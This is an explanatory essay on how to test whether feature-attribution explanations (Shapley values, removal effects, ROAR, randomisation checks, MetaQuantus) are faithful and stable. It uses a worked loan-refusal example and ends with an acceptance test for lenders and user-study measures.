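Two attributions for the refused applicant show how much depends on the tester's settings. The Shapley values are 2 for missed payments, 2.5 for high debt and 1 for short history. The removal effects, or how far the score falls when each input is reset alone, are 2, 3.5 and 2 respectively.

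| Test | Shapley values | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one input reset at a time | 0.67 | **0** |
| Infidelity, every possible group reset | **0.57** | 1.14 |
| Faithfulness correlation, groups of one | 0.76 | **1.00** |
| Faithfulness correlation, groups of two | **0.84** | 0.28 |

The removal effects are exactly right for single changes but count the interaction twice when debt and history change together. Which method scores higher therefore depends on the group size, under both formulas. A buyer would learn very little from a vendor's report of "a faithfulness correlation of 0.84" without the group size. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can adjust such settings until they get the result they want.

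### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution also puts the inputs in order. A deletion curve records the score as the tester resets inputs one after another, starting with the most important. An insertion curve starts from the reference and restores the inputs in the same order. If $S_k$ is the set of the *k* highest-ranked inputs and the tester takes *L* steps, the averages along the two curves are

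$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr], \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x^{S_k})$$

The deletion version, known as AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), tests whether removing the top-ranked inputs makes the model's score fall quickly. The insertion version tests whether restoring them makes the score recover quickly. Higher values are better for both.

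When factors are deleted in the order debt, missed payments, short history, the score falls from 5.5 to 2 and then to 0. When missed payments come first and debt second, it falls from 5.5 to 3.5 and then to 0. Higher averages are better on both the deletion and insertion tests. Ranking debt first does better on deletion, averaging 3.63 against 3.25, but ranking missed payments first does better on insertion, averaging 2.75 against 2.63. The two tests conflict as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did earlier, because the deletion and insertion curves repeat those measures for lists of different lengths.

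### Inputs the model has never seen

All of these metrics depend on how the model scores altered cases. In the loan example, every altered case describes a possible applicant. But in a real credit file, utilisation is the card balance divided by the credit limit, so resetting only one of these three fields creates a record that no applicant could have. If the score then falls, the tester can't tell whether it fell because the input mattered or because the record was impossible.

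In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. Their image model correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary test pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new model trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the altered pictures, so the original model must have failed mainly because they were so unlike its training data.

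For credit models, an easier precaution is to change linked fields together. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, recommend treating strongly correlated inputs as one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, put limit, balance and utilisation in one block and always replaced all three together. They tested this on simulated applicants whose true risk of default they could calculate. Their model was about as accurate on records that mixed blocks from a refused and an approved applicant as on the refused applicants' own records. This is encouraging, but they didn't check whether the combinations across blocks were plausible.

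### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain). The explanation method ranks the pixels in every training and test picture, and the tester replaces a share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, with an uninformative value. The tester then trains models from scratch on the altered pictures and measures their accuracy. A better explanation method causes a larger fall in accuracy.

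The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, with the four informative inputs last, seemed to do well because accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until the tester had removed the 12 useless inputs, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine the explanations of 15 noisy copies of each picture did far better.

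One objection to ROAR is that the retrained model isn't the one the explanation described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), however, describes ROAR as more an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

Suppose a lender's files record missed payments in two fields that always agree, and its model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first field is correct. But if the tester deletes that field everywhere and retrains, as ROAR requires, the new model will use the second field and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation will score as worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of deletion to detect such duplicates. This may work, but it can't show which duplicate the original model used.

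Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a simple case of the opposite error. The correct label always equals the first of two unrelated inputs. An explanation that highlights whichever input the model uses will sometimes highlight the second. One that always highlights the first contains no information about the model, yet it gets the better ROAR score because deleting the first input removes all information about the label.

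Song and colleagues found a similar problem with real images. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, but one type of blur improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another did so in 76. This happened largely because ROAR gives better scores when the deleted pixels form solid patches. When the researchers deleted half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained models still reached 71% accuracy, compared with only 28% when the deleted half was one random rectangle. These results come from images, and the bias may differ in tables of credit data.

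ROAR can still help a researcher find out which inputs carry information in a dataset. It is a poor test of a refusal notice, because the lender has to describe the particular model it used to refuse the applicant. The lender should keep that model fixed and make the altered cases as realistic as possible.

### The three choices inside a metric

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even when every case is realistic, as they did in the loan example. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs, compared three explanations of it, and found that a different explanation scored best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Switching on an input never lowered the model's score, so the disagreement didn't depend on a peculiar model.

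To locate the source of such conflicts, they wrote metrics in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, and the other symbols stand for three choices. The comparisons, *ν*, are the altered cases that the tester compares with the original. The assessment, *ℓ*, is what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison. The aggregation, *𝒜*, combines the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations as the original metric does.

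| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the fall in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of inputs reset | Larger attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked inputs replaced, in steps | The score falls | Average |
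| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked inputs altered by random noise | The score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | All other inputs removed | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked inputs restored, in steps | The score is high | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Lower-ranked inputs altered by random noise | The score hardly changes | Average |

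The table shows what a buyer gets with each metric. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, use the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. The reversal in the loan example occurs because the tester both resets different inputs and wants a different response.

### Why "faithful" is an incomplete instruction

Shanklin and colleagues considered three explanations for the disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They might share one idea but fill in its details differently. Or they might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error.

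They argue that the eight metrics disagree because they differ in their details. Calculation error can't be the cause, because the formulas define different quantities and would give different results even if the tester calculated each one perfectly. Rival ideas of accuracy aren't the cause either, they say, because all eight metrics measure accuracy by how the model scores the original and altered cases.

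They also argue, without relying on the eight metrics, that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which a bare list of inputs doesn't do. For example, "high debt" could mean that the score depends on debt, or that debt alone is enough to produce the score.

This second argument is stronger. Their common form allows only metrics that use the model's scores for the original and altered cases, so it isn't surprising that the eight share that standard. ROAR doesn't fit the form because it changes the model. A test of whether the model's internal computation runs through the named inputs, which Shanklin and colleagues mention as a possible rival idea of faithfulness, wouldn't fit either. They limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of reasons for prediction models, and it seems right within those limits.

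### How Wells Fargo researchers proposed to choose refusal reasons

If the word "faithful" doesn't supply the details a metric needs, the lender has to find them in the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues tried this on the method of Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

The procedure calculates Shapley values for the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and an approved reference profile. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The procedure groups related inputs and gives the groups with the largest values as the reasons.

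Nair and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated credit card customers. One applicant had a predicted default probability of 85.8%, against a limit of 25%. Taken separately, two measures of overdue payments had the largest values, so a notice with two reasons would have named the same problem twice. After grouping, overdue payments accounted for 76% of the gap and the age of the applicant's credit history for 30%. (The shares exceed 100% because other inputs counted in the applicant's favour.)

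This is a way to choose reasons, but it also contains a faithfulness metric. Shanklin and colleagues proved that picking the *k* largest groups gives the same result as picking the notice *N* with the highest value of

$$\text{Corr}_{G \sim \kappa}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus G}),\ \frac{|N \cap G|}{k}\Bigr)$$

where *G* is a set of groups to reset, and *κ* gives each set a weight that comes from the Shapley formula. The second term is the share of the notice's reasons that *G* includes. A notice does well if the score falls most when the tester resets the reasons it names. In the loan example, where each group is a single input, the correlations are 0.62 for high debt, 0.35 for missed payments and −0.21 for short history, the same order as the Shapley values.

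They then asked which choices in this metric a US refusal notice can justify, considering the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose and the purposes it serves. All three support a reference near the line between approval and refusal, like the one in the loan specification. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues demonstrated it with a much stronger one, which had a default probability of only 1.6%.

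The effect is clearest for another of their applicants, whose default probability was 29.4%. This applicant exceeded the 25% limit by about 0.22 in log-odds but differed from the reference by 3.24. The procedure therefore explained a difference almost 15 times as large as the one that led to the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues found no such clear support for the way Shapley values divide interactions. Suppose a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds but add nothing separately, while overdue payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would include only overdue payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were wrong,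 the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues give lenders firm advice about the reference, but they don't settle how to treat interactions, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work.

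### Whether purpose can settle the disagreement

Some researchers have drawn a bleaker conclusion from the conflicts between metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who judged that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who doubted that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for graph networks. *BAGEL* (2022) argued that no single measure of faithfulness works for every dataset and type of explanation. If a developer can always find one metric on which an explanation scores well and another on which it scores badly, a claim of faithfulness seems to mean little.

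The loan example supports a more hopeful view. The conflict between debt and missed payments arose when the reference was an applicant with none of the three problems. The purpose of the notice suggests that the lender should instead use an approved applicant who has missed payments but neither of the other problems. With that reference, debt ranks first on both metrics. Its comprehensiveness is 3.5, against 2 for short history and 0 for missed payments. Its sufficiency is 2, against 3.5 for each of the others. Debt also ranks first on both metrics if the approved applicant has missed payments and a short history.

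The purpose of an explanation can still leave more than one comparison group to choose from. Sudjianto and Burakov compared simulated refusals with two sets of applicants who had only just been approved. One set was a random sample, and the other contained those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between the sets changed the main reason given for 32% of refusals.

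In an extreme case, the refused applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, the overdue account was by far the main reason for refusal, and card borrowing counted slightly in the applicant's favour. When the applicant was compared with similar applicants, who all had overdue accounts too, card borrowing was the main reason. Both comparisons follow the advice to stay near the line, and both describe the model correctly.

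The bleak conclusion still seems too strong. Faithfulness is a workable goal for a lender that has already written down what it claims in its notice, as in the specification for the loan refusal, though it is a poor goal for a developer who wants one number to certify an explanation for every use. The lender can test its claim by resetting the named inputs, as in comprehensiveness, and checking whether it would now approve the loan. High debt passes this test, but missed payments fail it, even against the spotless reference. Missed payments did better on sufficiency, but that doesn't count against the notice, because the lender never claimed that debt alone would have led to a refusal.

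## Checking whether the measurements and the explanations are reliable

A metric that suits the notice's claim can still give bad scores to good explanations, and an explanation that passes a test once can change the next time someone generates it. A lender needs to check for both problems before sending a notice. It should start with the metric, because it may use the metric to choose an explanation method.

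### Planted-answer tests

The most direct check uses a case where the tester already knows the right answer. In a planted-answer test, a researcher creates data in which only certain inputs determine the outcome, trains a model on the data and checks whether the explanation names those inputs. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built an early benchmark of this type and found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to credit inputs that didn't matter. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted answers by modifying existing datasets and found deficiencies in all three types of explanation they tested.

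Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used real photographs. They arranged four in a square, two from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes, and used the explanation method to show which parts of the square led the model towards "tabby". The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the two tabby pictures. This assumes that evidence for a tabby appears only in pictures of tabbies, which is reasonable when the other pictures show sports cars. The same assumption is harder to defend for another pair they used, the Bernese Mountain Dog and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, which look alike.

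The main weakness of planted answers is that the model may not use them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with planted objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures while using only the objects at the edge. A correct explanation would highlight only those objects, but it would lose marks on the test for missing the ones in the centre.

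The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose a tester invents applicants, refuses everyone with high debt, and happens to give only those same people high card utilisation. A model that looks only at utilisation will make every decision correctly, but an explanation that says so will fail the test because the test treats debt as the true reason. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews the planted-answer tests for tabular data and finds that many of them define the true reason without reference to the model.

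Zhang and colleagues addressed this by building the model by hand as well as the data. They set the weights of a 17-layer network so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. They therefore knew exactly which pixels mattered. DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based method for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour. *XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs each of its artificial tabular datasets with a handmade model. A method that fails on such a model has a real fault, but one that passes may still fail on a messier model trained on data.

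The loan example is also a handmade model, and it shows that knowing a model's formula doesn't always tell you which numbers an explanation should give. High debt contributes 2.5 points according to the Shapley values and 3.5 according to the removal effects, and both figures follow correctly from the formula. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by making every relevant pixel count equally. A lender can avoid it by building a test model in which it already knows whether the claim in its notice is true, for example the claim that resetting high debt alone reverses the refusal.

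### Randomisation checks

An easier check needs no known answer. If somebody scrambles what a model has learned, an explanation of the model should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions of this check for image models. In one, the tester replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the explanations before and after. In the other, the tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new model on them. The new model can only memorise the shuffled labels, so its explanations should look nothing like the original model's.

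Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, failed because its heat maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. An engineer using them to look for a fault in the model would mostly have seen outlines of the objects in the picture.

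After scrambling, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients heat map, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution had changed little. But the plus and minus signs had become random, and once the researchers took them into account, the correlation with the original fell to about zero. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies by the input, which makes the picture appear in the heat map whatever the model does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication and found that integrated gradients responded to scrambling, as did every other method tested that doesn't modify the gradients.

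*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to rank methods by how much their explanations change when a network's upper layers are scrambled. First, random noise gets close to the best possible score, because two noisy heat maps have nothing in common. Second, a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in a picture, scrambling the upper layers cannot make the lake affect the output. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry signals around the scrambled layers, so their outputs change less than one would expect. In Binder and colleagues' tests, Guided Backpropagation scored badly on the scrambling test but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the picture and observed the output.

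Whether a method fails this check may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. An explanation that doesn't depend on the model still can't explain it, but the check is best used only to catch extreme cases. A lender can shuffle the repayment outcomes in its training data, retrain the model, and see whether the refusal reasons change. If most applicants get the same reasons as before, the explanation software is probably not describing the model.

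### MetaQuantus

Planted answers and scrambling mostly test explanation methods. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) used a tool called MetaQuantus to test the metrics that score explanations. They reasoned that nobody can verify whether a metric gives the right score to an explanation of a real neural network, but anyone can check whether the metric is consistent. Its results should barely change when a small disturbance to the picture or the model leaves the prediction unchanged, and should change a lot when a large disturbance changes the prediction.

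For each type of disturbance, MetaQuantus asks two questions. It uses a statistical test to compare the metric's scores before and after. It also checks rankings: after a small disturbance the metric should put the explanation methods in the same order, and after a large one it should give lower scores than before. This produces four numbers between 0 and 1, and their average is the overall score:

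$$\text{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(\text{IAC}_{NR} + \text{IAC}_{AR} + \text{IEC}_{NR} + \text{IEC}_{AR}\bigr)$$

IAC is the result of the statistical test, and IEC is the result of the ranking check. NR (noise resilience) marks the small disturbances, and AR (adversary reactivity) marks the large ones. The software reverses IAC for large disturbances so that a higher score is always better. The table gives some results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ranges cover disturbances to the picture and to the model.

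| Metric | Same ranking after a small disturbance | Worse score after a large one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.48 |
| Pixel flipping (a deletion curve) | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game (is the top pixel on the object?) | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.54 |
| Complexity (how spread out the attributions are) | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.56 |

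The figure of 0.33–0.34 for faithfulness correlation means that, after a disturbance too small to change the prediction, this metric ranked the explanation methods about as consistently as chance would. Hedström and colleagues ranked three methods, and two random rankings of three items agree on a third of the positions on average. The complexity metric's rankings never changed, but it rarely gave a worse score when the prediction had changed.

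No metric in the study came close to a perfect score, and Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Their experiments cover only images. A lender can use a simpler check from Fresz and colleagues, who rank the explanation methods separately on each test case and then calculate how far the rankings agree. If a metric scores LIME above Shapley values for half the applicants and below them for the other half, its average is little help in predicting which method will score higher for the next applicant.

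### Whether rankings of methods carry over

A buyer can skip this work and choose the method that won a published benchmark only if rankings from one setting hold in another. Two large benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether they do.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. The benchmark covered three types of input: ordinary images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which describe a shape as a set of points in space. Each type had three datasets and three model architectures, which made 7,560 combinations in all. The metrics often disagreed. For four of the methods on images, the ranks from different metrics were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases.

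Averaged over the metrics, though, the rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or architecture to another, except for Grad-CAM, its relatives and layer-wise relevance propagation. The rankings did not carry over between types of input. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th of 17 methods on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds. Methods that approximate Shapley values also differed widely. Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many references, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness, while Kernel SHAP had a median faithfulness rank of 15th on images. A buyer therefore can't infer much from the word "SHAP" in a product description.

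Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They used six metrics to test 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical image datasets. The three models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer; and CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. The table shows the overall rankings of five of the methods.

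| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradients | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |

The rankings also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of any method on ImageNet, at 2.67, but the worst on CT scans, at 7.78.

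These exact ranks need some caution. In the supplementary tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, two of the six metrics have identical values throughout, so one measurement in effect counts twice. In the same tables, Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 4.50, which is no longer the best. On two of the medical sets, the ResNet-50 model assigned almost every picture to a single class, which leaves little to explain. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training because both have the same underlying design, but the ViT-Base listed in the supplement for ImageNet divides pictures into smaller patches than CLIP does.

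The raw scores still support their main point. On ResNet-50, small disturbances didn't change Occlusion's explanations for ImageNet pictures at all, but on the other two models, they changed its explanations more than those of most other methods.

The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. SmoothGrad moved the furthest in Kowsar and colleagues' rankings, and LATEC's main comparison leaves it out, though Klein and colleagues found in a side experiment that it brought no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. LATEC, too, found that the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM depends on the architecture. It matters more to a lender that rankings change with the type of input, because neither benchmark includes tabular data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one input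 at a time on 32 tabular datasets. It found that the quality of the explanations doesn't always correlate with how well the model predicts, so a model's accuracy is not a reliable guide to the quality of its explanations. The lender therefore has to test the methods on its own model.

### The effect of the reference

The lender should use the same reference each time it repeats a calculation, because a different reference changes the comparison being explained. In the loan example, suppose the reference applicant has a short credit history but neither of the other problems. This person also scores 0, so there are still 5.5 points to explain, but the Shapley values are different.

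| Reference applicant | High debt | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three problems | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Short history only | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |

Short history drops to zero because both applicants now have it, and high debt gets the whole point that the two inputs had shared. Both rows are correct, but someone reading only the second might wrongly conclude that the model ignores credit history.

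In practice, software often uses a sample of past applicants as the reference and averages over them. If none of the sampled applicants has high debt and a share *p* have a short history, high debt gets 2.5 + *p* points and short history gets 1 − *p*. If a share *q* have missed payments, missed payments get 2(1 − *q*). When nobody in the sample has a short history, missed payments are the second-largest reason if fewer than half of the sample have them, and short history is second if more than half do. If the true share of past applicants with missed payments is close to half, the second-largest reason depends on who happens to be sampled.

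### Repeating the calculation

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a German credit dataset and used SHAP to explain why it had confidently refused one applicant. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. Another run, with the same model and applicant, gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

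To measure how common this is, they ran each explanation five times, with a new sample of 100 reference cases each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. One of their measures is the overlap between the top *k* reasons in two runs, *A* and *B*, known as the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For the top three reasons, the overlap score is 1 if both lists contain the same inputs, 0.5 if they share two, 0.2 if they share one, and 0 if they share none. Hwang and colleagues found substantial disagreement across several datasets and types of model, even for predictions made with high confidence. Measuring how much the numbers changed could hide the problem. If the points for high debt fall from 2.5 to 2.2 and those for missed payments rise from 2 to 2.3, the numbers hardly change, but missed payments replace high debt as the top reason.

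Sampling can produce a wrong ranking of the inputs even when the reference is fixed. Suppose the software estimates the Shapley values in the loan example from a random selection of the orders in which inputs can be added, with the problem-free applicant as the reference. Missed payments add 2 points in every order, while high debt adds 3.5 if short history came before it and 1.5 if not. If short history comes before high debt in too few of the selected orders, the estimate wrongly puts missed payments first.

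| Orders sampled | Chance that a run puts missed payments first | Chance that five runs don't all agree on the top reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.015% | 0.08% |

More samples solve the problem here, but they help less when two reasons have almost the same value, so it is useful to know how large the gap between them is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) bases a measure of stability on how clearly an explanation separates the inputs it ranks. SHAP scored higher on this measure than the alternatives in most comparisons.

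Two common shortcuts only make an explanation look steadier. One is to fix the random seed, which makes the software print the same reasons every time, but those reasons still come from one random draw. The lender should record the seed so that an auditor can reproduce the notice, and vary the seed when testing. The other shortcut is to replace the reference sample with a few typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the results could differ sharply from those calculated with the full training data.

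### Small changes to the input

An applicant whose recorded income is off by a few dollars should normally get the same reasons. Kowsar and colleagues measure this kind of stability with a score called sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}(g, f, x) = \max_{\|e\| \le r} \bigl\|g(f, x+e) - g(f, x)\bigr\|$$

Here *g(f, x)* is the explanation of model *f* for input *x*, and *e* is any change to the input no larger than *r*. The score is the largest change in the explanation that any such *e* can produce, so lower is better.

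A low sensitivity score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, since software that gave every applicant the same reason would score zero, the best possible result. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, occlusion had the best sensitivity of the 11 methods (0) and the worst infidelity (0.090), while SmoothGrad had the worst sensitivity (0.773) and the best infidelity (0.075). The infidelity scores are close together, but they don't support the idea that a stable method is also accurate.

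A high score isn't always a fault either. If the lender's model treats debt above 40% of income as high, an applicant who moves from 41% to 39% should get a different explanation, because the model treats them differently. So the tester should look at cases where the reasons changed but the model's output hardly did.

### Retrained models of equal accuracy

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at separating customers who would default from those who wouldn't. Some inputs kept the same importance rank in every model and others did not, depending on how important they were.

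The stability of explanations also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five most important inputs across retrained versions of the same model. The average overlap, again measured by Jaccard similarity, was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models but only 0.38 for a neural network. The overlap between different types of model was 0.44, although their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. Correlations over all 47 inputs were much higher, from 0.83 to 0.98, because most inputs had little importance in every model. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a high correlation even though the main reasons shown to a customer would differ between models.

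Correlated inputs are a common cause of unstable rankings. If debt and card utilisation usually rise together, one model may rely mostly on debt and another, equally accurate, mostly on utilisation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. In its experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, the order of 23% of the pairs of inputs was unstable, and the order of the worst pair was about as predictable as a coin toss. Averaging the attributions of about 25 models made the values much steadier.

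That average is useful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It doesn't belong in a refusal notice unless the lender also makes its decisions with the average of the 25 models, because the notice must describe the model used to refuse the applicant. If the reason for a refusal changes after retraining, both reasons may have been correct. The change can still be unfair to an applicant who pays off a debt on the lender's advice, applies again, and is refused for a different reason. The lender should know how often this would happen before it replaces a model.

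### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang and colleagues credit Krishna and colleagues with naming this the "disagreement problem". In the loan example, missed payments have a much larger Shapley value than short history, but removing either one has the same effect.

A lender that sees such a conflict should first give both methods the same reference and enough samples that each produces the same result when rerun. If they still disagree, they are probably measuring different things. Shapley values divide the score among the inputs, while removal effects show what would happen if one input changed. The notice in the loan specification makes a claim about changing inputs, so the lender should test that claim directly and ignore the Shapley ranking where it conflicts with the result. Averaging the methods or taking a majority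 vote would produce a number that measures neither thing. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right, because two methods that use the same unsuitable reference can make the same mistake.

### An acceptance test

The lender can combine these checks into one test and run it before using an explanation method, and again whenever the model, the software or the reference changes.

| What to repeat | How often | What should block use |
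|---|---|---|
| The explanation of a small handmade model with a known answer | Once per software version | Any wrong reason |
| The explanations after shuffling the training outcomes and retraining | Once per explanation method | Most applicants still get the same reasons |
| The same calculation with a new seed and, if the software samples them, new reference cases | Five runs for each of 300 randomly chosen refusals | Any applicant gets different reasons in different runs |
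| The calculation with changes no larger than ordinary recording errors | 20 altered copies of each of the 300 applications | The top reason changes for more than 5% of applicants, although the decision stands and the score hardly moves |
| The check that changing the named inputs would reverse the refusal | Every refusal, against each kind of reference applicant in the specification | Any failure |
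| The explanations from retrained models of equal accuracy | 20 models, before a new model goes live | The top reason changes for more than 10% of the 300 applicants, until the lender has found out why |

The figure is 300 because the specification allows the reasons to change on repetition for at most 1 applicant in 100. If the true rate were higher, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no such applicant. A lender that wants to allow one such applicant would need to plan for 473 refusals from the start. The 5% and 10% limits are judgements. A lender with many closely related inputs may need to group them to meet either limit.

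When the reasons given for refusing an applicant change between runs, the lender should rerun the explanation with more samples. If two reasons still swap places because they are almost equal, the notice can name both, provided each passes the check on reversing the refusal. It should not name only the one that ranked first in a particular run. Because people can deliberately make an explanation look harmless, someone independent of the vendor and the team that built the model should choose the cases and run the test.

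## Testing explanations with the people who use them

An explanation can pass every check in the acceptance test and still not help the person who reads it. A loan officer may see "high debt" beside a refusal and uphold the refusal without noticing a letter in the file proving that the applicant has repaid the debt. An experiment can show whether officers would make this mistake less often without the explanation.

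### What a study can measure

| Measure | What the researcher records | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | How often people predict the model's output | An officer predicts whether the model would refuse a new applicant |
| Decision accuracy | How often the final decision is right | The officer overrules wrong refusals and upholds correct ones |
| Over-reliance | How often people accept a wrong output | The officer upholds a refusal that rests on an error in the file |
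| Under-reliance | How often people reject a correct output | The officer overrules a correct refusal |
| Time | How long each decision takes | Minutes per file |
| Confidence | How sure people say they are | "Weak", "moderate" or "strong" |
| Perceived clarity | What people say about the explanation | "Clear" or "confusing" |

Self-reported confidence and clarity are easy to collect but can mislead. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide eight loan requests each. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four types of explanation. People rated counterfactual explanations as harder to understand than feature attributions, yet in an exploratory analysis counterfactuals improved their decisions. The estimates suggest almost all the improvement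 came from cases where the AI was wrong.

That benefit needs to be confirmed in a second experiment, because in the planned analysis neither feature attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met the study's threshold of 0.01. But a lender that only asked people which explanation they understood best would have rejected the more promising one.

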